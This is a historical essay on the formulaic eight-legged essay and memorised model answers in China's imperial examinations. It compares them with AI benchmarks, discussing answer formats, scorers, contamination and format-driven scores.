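# Formulaic Essays in China's Imperial Examinations and the Gaming of AI Benchmarks

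## The examinations, the eight-legged essay and the AI benchmark

From 1370 to 1905, with a few interruptions, the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties of China chose officials by written examinations on the Confucian classics. From the late fifteenth century, the most important paper was the eight-legged essay, which candidates wrote on a line quoted from the classics, using parallel sentences and a fixed order of parts. Printers sold model essays, either successful answers or specially written ones, and candidates memorised them to prepare. Developers of AI systems now compare their products on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule and also fix the form of the answer. In both cases, a candidate or AI system that has learned the form well, or has met the question before, may score highly without the ability that the examiner is looking for. Historians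 and AI researchers have gathered quite different kinds of evidence on whether an examiner can tell a prepared performance from a competent one.

### The ladder of examinations

Candidates climbed through local, provincial, metropolitan and palace examinations. Under the Ming, according to Benjamin Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014), some 1.5 million men sat the local examinations every two years, in about 1,350 counties. Around 75,000 went on to the provincial examinations, held every three years in 17 provincial capitals, and about 6,000 to the metropolitan examination in Beijing. Those who passed sat a final palace examination, which settled their rank, and became *jinshi*, or palace graduates. The Ming produced roughly 25,000 of them from 89 examinations, an average of fewer than 300 each time. By 1850 the local examinations drew 4.5 million men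 and the provincial ones 150,000.

Passing the local examinations made a man a licentiate, which brought status and legal privileges but no government post. There were perhaps 30,000 licentiates in 1400 and half a million in 1600, but the whole bureaucracy had only about 20,000 posts. As the number of licentiates grew, the local degree lost value and only a higher degree led to office.

The government also had little other evidence by which to judge candidates. It maintained a school in every county, but Elman describes these schools as waiting stations where little teaching took place, and compares the result to admitting Americans to medical school on a board examination alone, with no college beforehand. Families paid for the actual education, which is one reason peasants and artisans hardly ever appear among the higher graduates. The government relied almost entirely on the examination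 to certify that a man could serve as a magistrate, judge or minister, and the examination tested what Elman calls non-technical moral and statecraft theory. The court assumed that someone who had absorbed the wisdom of the classics would govern well, but examiners could not observe him governing.

### Three sessions and sealed papers

The provincial and metropolitan examinations had the same three-session structure. The museum of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, describes the Qing routine in *科舉時代，考生怎麼熬過連續九天的殘酷考試？* ("How did candidates get through nine days of examinations?"). Each session lasted three days. On the first day officials called the roll, and instructors and clerks from the candidates' home districts stood by to identify them, because some candidates sent substitutes. Guards then searched each candidate, who collected his paper at the second gate and went to his cell.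 He handed in his answers on the evening of the third day. The provincial examination was held in the eighth month and the metropolitan one in the third month of the following year.

The content of the examinations changed in the second half of the eighteenth century. The Four Books are the *Analects* of Confucius, the *Mencius*, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*. The Five Classics are the older canon of *Changes*, *Documents*, *Odes*, *Rites* and *Spring and Autumn Annals*.

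| Session | Until 1756 | From 1793 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Essays on three lines from the Four Books and four lines from one classic of the candidate's choice | Essays on three lines from the Four Books, and a poem |
| Second | A discourse, documents in official style, and judgment questions (short legal rulings under a named statute) | Essays on one line from each of the Five Classics |
| Third | Policy questions on government, history or classical learning | Policy questions |

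The court made the change in steps, bringing back poetry in 1756–57 after almost four centuries without it, and approving questions on all five classics in 1787. According to the museum, candidates had specialised in one classic for so long that the court allowed a grace period and applied the new rule in full only in 1793.

The museum holds the second-session paper from the metropolitan examination of 1811, which consists of only five quotations. One, four characters from the *Odes*, refers to ten thousand people ploughing in pairs. Another, from the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, records that in summer Shusun Bao went to Jin. A candidate had to recognise each line, recall who said it or what it was about, know the approved commentary, and write an essay on it. The examiners were therefore partly testing memory of the canon, which makes it harder to separate honest learning from cramming.

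Marking was anonymous. Clerks sealed the candidate's name, and copyists recopied the whole paper in red ink, so the examiner saw neither the name nor the handwriting. Proofreaders checked the red copy against the black original. Candidates also had to keep any clue to their identity out of their essays. These precautions worked against favouritism, but they also meant the examiner could judge only the words on the page. He could not ask follow-up questions or find out how the candidate had come by a fine paragraph.

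### Wang Ao's essay, part by part

The practice of having candidates write prose on a line from the classics goes back to Wang Anshi (1021–1086), a reforming minister of the Song dynasty. *The Ba Gu Wen* (Kirkpatrick and Xu, 2012), whose title is the Chinese name of the eight-legged essay, traces the form to him and so gives it a life of some thousand years. That count is generous, because the detailed rules date from the Ming. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu placed the standardisation in the fifteenth century, and examiners began to require the form in the 1480s. The metropolitan examinations of 1903 and 1904 had already replaced the eight-legged essay with other prose when the court abolished the examinations altogether in 1905, the year reference works often give for the essay's end. It was therefore a fixed requirement for a little over four centuries.

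Wang Ao (1450–1524) was the most admired early master of the eight-legged essay. Qing collections reprinted his essays as models, and generations of candidates copied and studied them. Elman's *Classical Reasoning in Late Imperial Chinese Civil Examination Essays* translates one on a line from the *Analects*: "When the people have enough, how can the ruler alone have too ..." The line comes from a conversation in which Duke Ai, short of revenue after a bad harvest, asks You Ruo, a disciple of Confucius, what to do. You Ruo advises him to take a tenth of the crop. The duke objects that he cannot manage even on two tenths, and You Ruo answers with the line. The candidate received only the line and had to supply the conversation from memory.

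The candidate began by *breaking open the topic*. In about two sentences, he had to restate the meaning of the line and show that he knew its source. By convention, he could refer to people only indirectly at this stage. Wang writes that when the people below are prosperous, the ruler above will be prosperous. In the jargon, a candidate who missed the point here had "scolded the topic".

*Receiving the topic* took three to five sentences and developed the idea further without revealing the later argument. Wang explains the first statement by saying that the ruler's wealth is stored among the people, so he cannot be poor if they are rich.

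The essay proper began with the *beginning discussion*, which could take a few sentences or more than ten. Here Wang introduces You Ruo and the duke. He argues that the duke had raised taxes because he lacked resources, and that to secure those resources he should first have satisfied his people. At around this point, the candidate also had to write as if he were the sage whose words he was explaining, using the exclamations and connecting particles that readers associated with ancient speech. Qing scholars compared this to the vernacular drama of earlier dynasties, where an actor speaks in character.

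Up to this point the prose was fairly free. Then came the legs, pairs of passages in which each clause of the first half has a counterpart in the second with the same grammar and ideally the same rhythm. In the *initial leg*, whose first half is about households and second half about fields, Wang writes that if the ruler taxes lightly and lives frugally, households will have a surplus and no worries over caring for parents or raising children, and the fields will have grain in abundance and no one will be anxious about feeding the living or burying the dead.

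A short *transition* repeats the topic's question. The *middle leg* turns from the people to the ruler. It argues that he could have all the wealth kept in the villages without hoarding it in his treasury, and use all the wealth kept in the fields without piling it up in his vaults. He would then get whatever he requested and be prepared for any emergency.

The *later leg* illustrates this by listing what a state has to pay for. The first half covers sacrificial animals, grain, jades and silks for ritual and diplomacy. The second covers food and drink, carriages, horses, weapons and armour for official hospitality and war. Both halves end with the claim that the people would make up any shortfall, followed by the same rhetorical question about what shortage there would be.

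Wang returns to free prose in the *conclusion*. He argues that the tithe was meant to benefit the people but also gave the dynasty enough, and he asks why anyone would then raise taxes in search of prosperity.

### Where the writer had a choice

This famous essay has six legs, in three pairs, rather than eight. Kirkpatrick and Xu derive the name from four customary pairs (opening, middle, latter and concluding), but add that the last pair was optional and that some essays had as many as twenty legs. The passage that revealed a long topic more fully was also optional, and its position could vary. They print an essay by Tang Shunzhi, who came first in the examination of 1529, in which this passage follows the opening legs. Tang's topic was a remark by Mencius about a man named Zi Mo, who tried to hold to the middle between the egoism of one school and the indiscriminate love of another. Tang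 used two sets of opening legs and included the concluding pair that Wang left out. Pairs suited Tang's topic because it had two opposed sides. Wang arguably had the harder exercise, because he had to work out how to divide a single proposition into pairs.

Candidates had the most freedom in choosing what to put into the legs. The line from the *Analects* doesn't mention horses, jades or emergencies, so a candidate chose the cases, their order and how far each half should advance on the one before it. Fang Bao, who compiled an official anthology of Ming and Qing essays early in the Qianlong reign (1736–1796), praised Wang's essay for moving "from the shallow to the profound" and ending where the meaning of the passage ends. He thought later writers ingenious, but unable to do the same. So at least one expert reader believed he could tell an essay whose form followed its thought from one that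 merely had the form. But he was reading a celebrated essay at leisure and knew who wrote it, so his verdict is weak evidence of what a tired examiner could see in an anonymous red copy.

Candidates had much less choice of opinion. Under the Qing rules listed by the museum, the essay had to follow the Song commentators and could not cite other schools. The style had to be plain and elegant, without ornate diction, rare characters or stock phrases lifted from others. The last rule suggests that lifting was common. Even the conclusion, where a writer could step out of the sage's voice, became risky. In 1543 an essay from the Shandong provincial examination caused a dispute because its conclusion contained veiled criticism of the throne. Elman writes that the practice of ending with a rhetorical flourish declined after the dispute.

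Elman nonetheless rejects the usual view that the form left no room for thought. He points out that Wang uses the parallel legs to tell the ruler several times that, counter-intuitively, he will be richer if he does not raise taxes. He compares Wang to a virtuoso playing from a required score. This is persuasive about Wang as a writer but less so about the essay as a test. The advice against raising taxes came with the topic, so any candidate who drew that line had to arrive at it. Wang's own contribution is the arrangement, cadence and well-chosen examples. The essay could show an examiner that Wang understood the passage and wrote superbly, but not whether he would know what to do with a county whose granary was empty, because it assumes that the people would make up any shortage.

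### Why the form was fixed

The essay was short. Elman puts the usual length at 500 characters in the late Ming and over 700 in the mid-Qing, and Kirkpatrick and Xu report a similar increase, from 550 to 700. The basic structure stayed the same.

Defenders of a fixed form could argue that it helped both candidates and examiners. Candidates knew what they had to write, and they were unlikely to stray from the subject because the first two parts forced them to say immediately what the line meant. Since everyone answered the same topics in the same order of parts, examiners could compare openings directly and quickly spot a faulty parallel. This also made marking look fair, which mattered because so many families had staked so much on the result.

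Speed was probably the most important of these reasons. If the Ming's 75,000 provincial candidates had been spread evenly across 17 capitals, each set of examiners would have had about 4,400 candidates and, at seven essays each, about 31,000 essays to mark from the first session alone. Elman describes the eight-legged "grid" as a way to grade papers more efficiently, and says that the poem gave Qing examiners a second way, because its formal requirements were just as easy to check.

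In his encyclopedia entry *Examination Systems, China*, Elman writes that examiners did not have time to read each essay carefully, and that the final rankings were haphazard even for the eight-legged essay. He therefore warns against reading too coherent a purpose into what weary examiners did. An examiner in a hurry also relies on what he can check quickly, which is mostly what a candidate can learn by cramming, such as a correct opening, balanced clauses and the right commentary.

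Examiners did claim to look for more than that. *Evaluative standard for the eight-legged essay* (Gong and Gao, 2007) draws on a large collection of Qing examination essays to reconstruct four general requirements (purity, truthfulness, refinement and appropriateness) and four elements that examiners weighed: principle, rules, diction and *qi*, roughly the vital force of the prose. Rules and diction are matters of form, while principle concerns whether the candidate had understood the classics. None of these four elements directly measures whether he could run a district. According to the abstract of Elman's article on classical reasoning, the examinations turned the study of the classics into a contest of writing.

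### What a benchmark consists of

An AI benchmark, like an examination, consists of tasks, an answer format and a scorer. The answer format is the form a response must take to be scored, such as a chosen letter, a boxed number or, in the Chinese examinations, an essay of set parts. The scorer, which turns the response into a mark, can be an examiner, an answer key, a program or another AI model.

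A multiple-choice benchmark might include the question "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) spleen, (D) kidney." The model must answer with a single letter, and a short program looks for that letter in the response and compares it with the key. Some programs instead check which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability to. Either way, scoring costs almost nothing and two laboratories can compare their results. The eight-legged grid appealed to examiners for the same reasons. But a system that picks letters at random will get about a quarter of the marks, and one that describes the pancreas as "the organ behind the stomach" may get none for this question.

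A free-text item might read, "Pens cost 2 dollars for three. What do twelve pens cost? Show your reasoning and put the final number in a box." The program checks only the box, not the reasoning. A response that works out the price correctly but ends with "eight dollars" and no box scores zero, while one with muddled reasoning and an 8 in the box gets full marks. When there is no single right answer, as with a summary or a piece of advice, evaluators can hire people to grade the response or have a second AI model grade it against written criteria. Such a grader is closer to the Chinese examiner and can favor features such as length or tidy headings.

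The target competence is the ability a test is meant to certify. For the insulin item, it is some knowledge of physiology. For a whole benchmark, it is usually much broader, such as medical knowledge or programming skill, and people who quote the score often have something broader still in mind, such as whether the system would be useful in a clinic. The examinations had the same gap between writing an essay and doing a magistrate's job.

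### Three sources of a higher score

A test-taker's score can rise through more of the target competence, through format skill (a better command of the answer format and of what the scorer rewards), or through recall of the items themselves. A Ming candidate who was assigned the line about the people and the ruler might understand You Ruo's argument, be practised at opening topics and balancing clauses on any subject, or have memorised Wang Ao's essay. An AI model might correctly answer a question about the pancreas through knowledge of what the organ does, through skill at producing a letter and ruling out implausible options, or because the question and its answer were in its training data, which AI researchers call contamination.

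Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 multiple-choice items with four options each, and that a model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and recalls the correct letters for a further share *r*, its expected score is

*k* + *r* + (1 − *k* − *r*) / 4.

Model A can answer 60 questions without the options and has memorised no letters. Lucky guesses add 10, so its expected score is 70. Model B can answer only 50, but the letters for another 20 were in its training data and lucky guesses add 7.5, so its expected score is 77.5. Model C can answer 70 and would also score 77.5, but 15 per cent of its responses are a sentence with no letter in it, which the program marks as wrong. Its expected score is therefore about 66. The published order is B, A, C. If the evaluators remove the options, ask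 for the answer in words and have a careful person mark it, lucky guesses and memorised letters no longer add to the scores. C then scores 70, A 60 and B 50, which reverses the order.

The lost marks that had come from guessing are an example of format-driven performance, the part of a score that comes from fitting the answer format or scoring rule and would disappear if these changed while the competence required stayed the same. Model B also lost the marks it had earned from stored answer letters, but those marks came from recall. If it had stored the words of the answers as well, it would have kept the marks when the format changed, and new questions would have been needed to expose the recall. Model C shows that a format can also hide competence.

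Real cases are less clear-cut. Chinese officials were expected to know the *Analects* by heart, so recalling the canon counted as competence, but recalling someone else's essay on it did not. Officials also had to write well and in a prescribed form. Likewise, a model that cannot put a number in a box when told to has failed at something users care about. How much format skill counts as part of the competence being tested depends on what the examiner wants the score to predict, and test builders do not always state this.

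The relative importance of the three sources also shifts over time. When a test is new and little depends on it, few people have practised its format and its questions have not circulated, so competence probably explains most of the differences between scores. Once careers or sales depend on the result, the easiest way to raise a score may be to practise the format or collect the questions. This is the usual reading of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Collecting questions was quite feasible for candidates in China, since the Four Books contain fewer than 60,000 characters in total and examiners had to find topics in them every three years.

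## What candidates, critics and defenders said about memorised essays

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682) turned this shortage of topics into the best-known argument against the examinations. He complained that candidates now memorised essays about the classics instead of the classics themselves, though he did not object to memorising as such. Zhang Yixi (2020), in *從一目十行、日誦萬言看中國近世士人的博覽強記之風* (on wide reading and feats of memory among Chinese scholars), describes how, from the Song dynasty on, even ordinary scholars came under pressure to learn hundreds of thousands of words of the classics by heart. Examiners sometimes tested this directly. The historian Yang Nianqun (2017), in *痛打"时文鬼"* ("Thrashing the ghost of the examination essay"), quotes the diary of Zhu Zhisan, a boy in Hubei who asked his father in 1896 why he had to recite the *Mencius*. His father explained that examiners often gave only the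 opening words of a topic and expected candidates to write out the rest. If a candidate got stuck, the examiners would refuse to mark his essay, even if it was good.

### Gu's argument in numbers

*Record of Knowledge Gained Day by Day*, an Academia Sinica museum note on Gu's book of the same name, summarises his reasoning. Examiners could take only one or two hundred questions from any one classic. A candidate could therefore memorise essays on most of them and, if he was lucky with the topics, pass without thoroughly understanding the classic. In an essay on the licentiates, which Yang quotes, Gu adds that small boys could recite several dozen printed essays, change the wording a little and win a degree, while slower men grew old without one.

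As an illustration, suppose that one classic yields 150 likely topics, that a candidate has memorised essays on 120 of them, and that the examiners set four at random, the number Ming candidates answered on their chosen classic. The chance that he has prepared all four is

(120/150) × (119/149) × (118/148) × (117/147) ≈ 0.41.

The candidate will have at least three of the four about 82% of the time. The method took a lot of work. Memorising 120 essays of 500 characters each meant learning 60,000 characters, roughly the length of the Four Books.

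The odds also depend on how much the examiners read. Huang Zongxi (1610–1695), another prominent critic, wrote that they chose candidates on the classical essays alone, mainly the first, and called for the later papers only as a formality after they had decided. If Huang was right, a candidate needed luck with one topic rather than four. That topic came from the Four Books, so he also needed a stock of essays on those, but the odds are calculated the same way.

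| Likely topics | Essays memorised | Chance of having all four | Chance of having the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 41% | 80% |
| 150 | 60 | 2% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 20% |

The argument is weakest on the number of possible topics. Chung (1966), in an account of the Hanlin Academy, where the court trained its best graduates, points out that examiners could set an essay on any line of the Four Books and Five Classics. That would make thousands of topics, and a candidate would almost never have memorised essays for all the ones he was set. Gu's figure makes sense only if examiners kept reusing the same lines, perhaps because many others gave a writer too little to work with. Examiners could also defeat guessing by joining fragments of text into a topic that nobody had prepared.

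### A year's work, by the day

Xu Sanli (1625–1691), who became a palace graduate in 1661, made his own list of possible topics. 文物館週記, the museum's weekly, describes the study plan he based on it. Xu argued that a candidate could do three years' hard work in one if he cut himself off from company and kept to a daily schedule. The candidate would spend the first half of the year on the Four Books and the second half revising them and preparing for the second and third sessions. He would have assignments every morning and evening, and extra compositions each month. By the end of the year he would have covered more than a thousand topics and written nearly two hundred essays. He could then spend the remaining two years revising at leisure and practising with friends, writing five to seven essays a day (the first session required seven).

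Xu's plan partly supports Gu. Xu, who had passed at the highest level, thought of preparation as working through a finite list of topics. But his list was several times longer than Gu's, even allowing for its covering the Four Books as well as a classic, and he expected the candidate to write his own essays. Someone who followed the plan would have become very good at the form, whether or not he met a topic he had prepared.

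Xu also cared about learning, and held lecture meetings at Haichang. *許三禮の海昌講會と黃宗羲「海昌五經講義」* (Nitta Motonori, 2015) studies the lectures on the Five Classics that Huang Zongxi gave there. Huang was one of the sharpest critics of cramming and Xu wrote the most methodical plan for it, but they evidently got on well enough. Someone later stuck a slip on the manuscript of the plan with an instruction to delete it and not copy it out. Nobody knows why, or whether any candidate ever followed the plan.

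### Models for sale

Candidates could easily buy essays to learn. Gu complained that "the eight-legged essay flourishes while the six classics wane", and that the "eighteen rooms" had driven out the histories. According to Academia Sinica, the rooms were originally the quarters where eighteen examiners marked the papers. The name passed to collections of model essays because the examiners had begun to compile them, so candidates who bought one were learning directly from a marker what markers liked. The government also approved reprints of model essays in 1587, so a student who learned them was following official guidance as much as evading the test.

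By the Qing, official and commercial presses were producing examination books in enormous numbers, and candidates could learn a good deal from some of them. Jiang Yong's dictionary of more than two hundred people mentioned in the Four Books went through sixteen editions, according to 文物館週記. Chen Hongmou thought that candidates wrote hollow essays because the usual commentaries told them so little about people and institutions. His reference book, published in 1771, added maps and drawings of ritual vessels. In his more tactical guide to the policy questions, Hou Fengbao advised candidates to give plenty of detail on the classics and history but to keep answers on current affairs short, partly because they might touch on something forbidden.

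Candidates kept memorising essays after the court dropped the eight-legged essay. In 1904, Zhu Zhisan noted down the advice to learn twenty successful papers by heart and copy their turns and cadences. A year later, a magazine contributor claimed that a handful of books costing ten taels of silver would last a candidate all his life and could make him chief minister. Yang reasonably doubts this, since the writer was arguing about the abolition of the examinations and had good reason to exaggerate.

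### Seven failures

A candidate could know the models thoroughly and still fail. Ai Nanying (1583–1646) entered his county school in 1600 and by 1619 had failed the provincial examination seven times. In the preface to his collected examination essays (translated in "Life in the Examination Hell," in *Chinese Autobiographical Writing*), he says he kept changing his style to please the examiners. He first wrote like the philosophers and historians of the Qin and Han dynasties, and the examiners found him uncultivated. He then imitated Wang Ao and Tang Shunzhi, the masters of the form, and they found him outdated. Finally he drew on old commentaries and the prose writers of the Tang and Song, and they were still unimpressed.

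Wang Ao had been dead for most of a century by then. Gu also wrote that the fashion in essays changed with every examination. Candidates therefore had to keep buying recent model essays, from which they learned, in part, what examiners currently liked, and this had little to do with the classics or government.

Ai blamed the marking. At the licensing examinations, which a student had to pass to remain a candidate, one commissioner read thousands of papers. The provincial graders marked papers between drafting documents and judging cases. Ai also described conditions that made it hard to write well. He was too short-sighted to read the topics on the clerk's board and had to whisper to his neighbours to ask what they were. To stop candidates from changing places, officials tied the chairs in each row together with bamboo, so whenever one man moved, the handwriting of everyone in the row suffered.

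He calls the successful essays "empty, inferior, unsophisticated, and shallow", but he doesn't quote any of them, and having failed seven times, he is not the best judge of them. With so few places available, a good writer could fail repeatedly even if the marking was fair. His account of his own behaviour is more useful. He admits that he changed his approach to suit the graders, which hurt his pride somewhat. He didn't want to abolish the examinations. He meant to give his essays to his young son, so that the boy would avoid his mistakes and "master the trick of following popular trends".

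### Reciting good government

Chung argues that the policy questions of the third session were easier to prepare for than the essay, though they seem much harder and critics of the essay often put their hopes in them. Examiners had been asking about administration in much the same terms since the Han dynasty, over a thousand years earlier, and struggled to think of anything new. Because they wanted general statements and precedents rather than specialised knowledge, candidates recited model answers on government. A candidate who was asked how to prevent floods could quote the classics, cite earlier cases and conclude that if society were harmonious there would be no more floods. Chung says this is why the Qing government tested Hanlin trainees on poetry and verse instead. The authorities believed that a good poem or essay revealed a man of thought and taste, who could learn administration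 once he had a post.

Yang thinks much better of the policy questions, and some of his examples are impressive. In the palace examination of 1808, candidates had to discuss the management of five rivers around Tianjin. Wu Xinzhong took them one by one, recommending embankments for one river and diversion channels for another where he thought embankments would not hold. In 1811 Jiang Liyong traced flooding to silt where the Yellow River met the Huai, and proposed a dam to weaken the Yellow River's current. Yang argues that nobody who had studied only eight-legged essays could have answered such questions.

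Yang's own material also supports Chung's point about repetition. Examiners repeatedly asked why *baojia*, a system that made neighbouring households watch one another, had burdened the people under Wang Anshi but worked for the Ming official Wang Shouren. They set this question in Zhejiang in 1821 and 1839, and in the palace examinations of 1835, 1841 and 1865. Long Qirui answered in 1841 that everything depended on the men in charge rather than the law, and Chongqi, who came first in 1865, answered in the same way. Yang accepts that most candidates followed a set pattern here. They may well have believed what they wrote, but an examiner could not tell whether they did.

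Many examiners hardly read the papers that came after the classical essays. In 1733 the Yongzheng emperor complained that once examiners had approved a man's classical essays, they passed his policy answers without reading them carefully. Zhong Yulong, who sat the examinations in their last years, remembered that the later papers only had to be free of faults and rarely won anyone a degree. The emperor had little reason to invent a failing in his own system, so his complaint is stronger evidence than Huang's similar one.

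### The case for the essay

Elman defends the form by comparing it to a musical score that a skilled writer could perform. Besides Wang Ao's rebuke of a ruler over taxes, *Classical Reasoning in Late Imperial Chinese Civil Examination Essays* includes Wang's essay on the line "Is it not a joy to have friends come from afar?" Wang argues that people share the same moral nature, so a man who studies sincerely will draw others to him and complete himself in the process. Elman reads this essay as a celebration of the community of scholars. The two essays show that a writer could use the form to make substantive arguments about subjects as different as taxation and friendship.

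Fang Bao included Wang's tax essay in his official anthology, *Authorized Essays on the Four Books*, and praised the older masters as truthful and concrete. But the anthology also allowanyone with a good memory to learn the essay by heart. The better a model essay was, the less an examiner could infer about a candidate from an anonymous paper that resembled it.

Yang defends the system as a whole. He argues that late Qing reformers reduced it to the eight-legged essay because that made it easier to attack. Kang Youwei, a leader of the reform movement of 1898, told the emperor that the essay, not the court, was to blame for the loss of Taiwan. Yang also thinks Gu overstated his case, and that Gu's account fits boys preparing for the local examinations better than men at the higher levels. Successful provincial candidates averaged about 30 years old and palace graduates 37, and Yang finds it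 hard to believe that they had read nothing but model essays for twenty years.

He is probably right about their reading, but that doesn't show that it got them through the examinations. One of his main examples, Guan Tingfen, recorded in his diary that he read histories, works on geography and mathematics, and Gu's own book. Guan sat examinations all his life and was still a licentiate when he died.

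The poet Yuan Mei's experience suggests another way in which examination success might not reflect learning. He compared studying examination essays to keeping company with a vulgar guest and forcing a smile. He did it for half a year, passed the metropolitan examination and did not touch such an essay again for forty years. For a man of his gifts, the form was a separate skill that he could pick up quickly and drop. This supports the critics' claim that the form had little to do with learning, but it also means that the requirement burdened able men less than the critics feared.

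### Winners and losers as witnesses

Gu failed the provincial examination in 1630 and 1639, Ai failed it seven times, and Huang never passed it. Their resentment is a reason to treat their criticism with caution, although they had also done the preparation themselves. Successful candidates made similar complaints. Zhang Zhidong, who placed third in the palace examination of 1863, wrote in his paper that scholars wore themselves out on the essay and took office without knowing the statutes. When defenders later cited the great ministers the examinations had produced, Zhang replied that these men had mostly learned their work after taking office, and that a better test might have found more of them.

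Zuo Zongtang, a general and statesman who never passed the metropolitan examination, was ambivalent about essay training. He told his son in 1861 that the better men became at the eight-legged essay, the more mediocre they were. Two years later he wrote that he could not find enough essay-trained men to help him with military administration, and that the one or two he had were easier to reason with than the rest. Few other witnesses had worked with such men, but his favourable judgment was based on only one or two of them.

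Critics and defenders, whether they had passed or failed, all describe candidates learning model essays, and the book trade confirms that candidates bought them, so the practice was plainly well known and common. These accounts do not establish how many men passed because of it, because friends who might know what a candidate had memorised did not see his marked paper, and the examiner who saw it did not know what he had memorised.

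The statesman Zeng Guofan, who had passed the examinations, assured his brothers in 1844 that bad essays sometimes got lucky but good ones were never overlooked. Ai would have disputed the claim about good essays. Both men agreed that bad essays sometimes succeeded, but neither estimated how often. An estimate would have required comparing the winning papers with the printed collections line by line.

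## What surviving answer papers show: the legal judgment questions

Wu Jingjie, a historian at Academia Sinica, compared real answers to the judgment questions with printed models and the statutes in *明清時代的判語考試與法律知識* ("Judicial Terms and Legal Knowledge in the Ming and Qing Periods", 2020). Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the essays, which were a larger part of the examination. The first Ming emperor added the judgment questions to the second session in 1384, apparently because he wanted officials who knew the law. Candidates had to answer five each time.

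### From cases to titles

Examiners under the Tang dynasty (618–907) gave candidates a legal case to decide. In one case, an informer hurrying to report a rebellion reaches a mountain pass around midnight, and the gate officer refuses to open because of the hour. The informer climbs over, then denounces the officer and confesses to his own illegal crossing. The candidate had to argue who was guilty of what. The Tang government used real cases at first, but candidates found ways to game them, so it switched to invented cases based on the classics. Candidates prepared for those too. The poet Bai Juyi wrote ninety-nine practice rulings and added the one from his own examination.

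Ming examiners gave only the title of a statute, such as "Signing documents on behalf of a colleague". The candidate invented an offender, whom he called So-and-so, and condemned him in parallel prose, mostly in phrases of four and six characters. He began with the principle behind the law, usually illustrated from history, then accused So-and-so of breaking it and sentenced him. The candidate said very little about what So-and-so had done, and often just reworded the title.

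The statute on signing for a colleague prescribes eighty strokes of the heavy stick. It adds one degree if the man signed because a file had gone missing, and a heavier penalty if he altered the contents in a way that amounted to a worse crime. Wu prints four answers on this statute, attributed to men who became palace graduates in 1529, 1565, 1568 and 1610. None gives the number of strokes or mentions the missing file. The punishment proposed in the last is a rap from Confucius's staff. Three of the four cite the precedents of Chen Fan, who refused to sign the papers on Li Ying, and Kou Zhun, who refused to sign for Chen Shu.

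A candidate could therefore learn a title and a matching ruling without reading the code. Wu concludes that the questions tested skill in writing official documents rather than in judging cases. Even this overstates what they tested, since an official document normally contains some facts.

### How the pool shrank

Examiners liked their five titles to match, which made the questions easier to guess even though the code had about 460 statutes. In 1469 they chose five titles of six characters each, and in 1472 five titles of five characters each. In 1475 every title ended in "not according to rule", so candidates had to condemn faulty cloth, stock-keeping, treatment of sick animals, punishments and workmanship. Choosing titles of equal length became a firm habit in the mid-sixteenth century and lasted into the Qing.

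Examiners shortened titles that did not fit. In 1460 they cut the dragon and phoenix from "Weaving forbidden silks with dragon and phoenix patterns" to reduce it to six characters. In Shandong in 1654, they shortened "Illicitly breaching river dykes" to "River dykes", which no longer names an offence. A candidate who knew the code could presumably work out what the examiners meant, but so could one who had learned only the usual titles.

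The examiners' wish for titles of matching length explains their choices at least as well as the historian Wada Masahiro's view that they chose titles on issues they cared about. Wada noticed that a statute forbidding officials to go out to welcome and see off their superiors came up in seven of 31 Ming provincial examinations, and took this as a plea for honest officials. Wu objects that the Ming held nearly a thousand provincial examinations, and that the statute appears in only three of the 52 metropolitan sets he examined.

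Whole sets of titles also reappeared. The five titles of the 1466 metropolitan examination were used together again in 1505. Of the eleven metropolitan examinations held between 1547 and 1577, Wu lists eight that used only old titles. Under the Qing, the set used in Sichuan in 1738 reappeared in the metropolitan examination of 1742, and Hunan's 1741 set reappeared in 1756 in Shuntian, the prefecture around Beijing.

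Wu's appendix gives 25 Qing provincial sets from 1654 to 1756, including one in which he restored two damaged titles. Sorting the sets by the length of their titles clearly shows the effect of matching.

| Characters in each title | Sets | Titles found in every one of these sets |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | Warrants; night curfew |
| Four | 7 | None |
| Five | 6 | Goods not made according to rule |
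| Six | 7 | Officials arriving late at their posts |

The 25 sets contain 125 questions but only 53 different statutes. If the examiners had drawn at random from the whole code, they would have used about 110. The publisher of a collection of model rulings from the Yongzheng reign (1723–1735) evidently noticed the habit. Earlier collections followed the order of the code, but this one sorted its rulings by the number of characters in the title.

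### Three papers from 1664

Academia Sinica's archives hold red copies of papers from the metropolitan examination of 1664, which included the title on officials arriving late at their posts. Wu prints three answers to it, by Li Yuanzhi, who placed 28th, Yin Xun, who placed 116th, and a candidate whose name and rank are unknown. All three answers use paired stock images.

| Pair of images | Li | Yin | Unnamed |
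|---|---|---|---|
| Music on the Eastern Mountain and mists of the Northern Sea (the pleasures of private life) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children on bamboo horses and a lute with a crane (the welcome and the modest luggage of a good official) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A ride to Yizhou and a single carriage to Bohai (officials who went promptly) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wheels buried at the capital's post station and brocade shown off at home (officials who did not go) | No | Yes | Yes |

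Some of the wording goes back to the Ming. In an anonymous Ming collection of rulings in four-six prose, So-and-so buries his fine wheels for nothing, with no jackals or tigers on the road, then takes drunken leave of his colleagues and shows off his brocade in his home village. The unnamed candidate of 1664 wrote that no one had heard of jackals or wolves blocking the road, yet So-and-so buried his wheels for nothing, and that after taking leave of his colleagues he still showed off his brocade in his home village. The two versions are closer in Chinese, where they share most of their characters. The single carriage also appears in another Ming collection.

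Yin's paper seems to contain a mistake. In it, the man who rides to Yizhou is Wang Dao, a minister who lived some three centuries after Wang Zun, the Han official in the histories' version of the story. The unnamed candidate names Wang Zun. Someone who had memorised the phrase without knowing the story could easily make this mistake, though the clerk who made the red copy could also have miswritten the name.

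The punishments are as vague as those in the Ming answers. Li would punish So-and-so a little for his negligence, under the statute. The other two would count the strokes by the day, which at least implies that the penalty rises with the delay, but they give no rate.

Wu finds that almost every phrase in Yin's answer and the unnamed one also appears in another candidate's paper or in a printed model. He does not accuse either man of cheating. He argues that the models overlapped so much that candidates who had studied different books could still produce similar answers. A single shared allusion would mean little, since educated men knew the same histories. It is much harder to explain by general reading why answers share the same pairs of images, joined in the same way and partly in the same words. These similarities are good evidence that the candidates had learned formulas, though they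 do not show which book the formulas came from.

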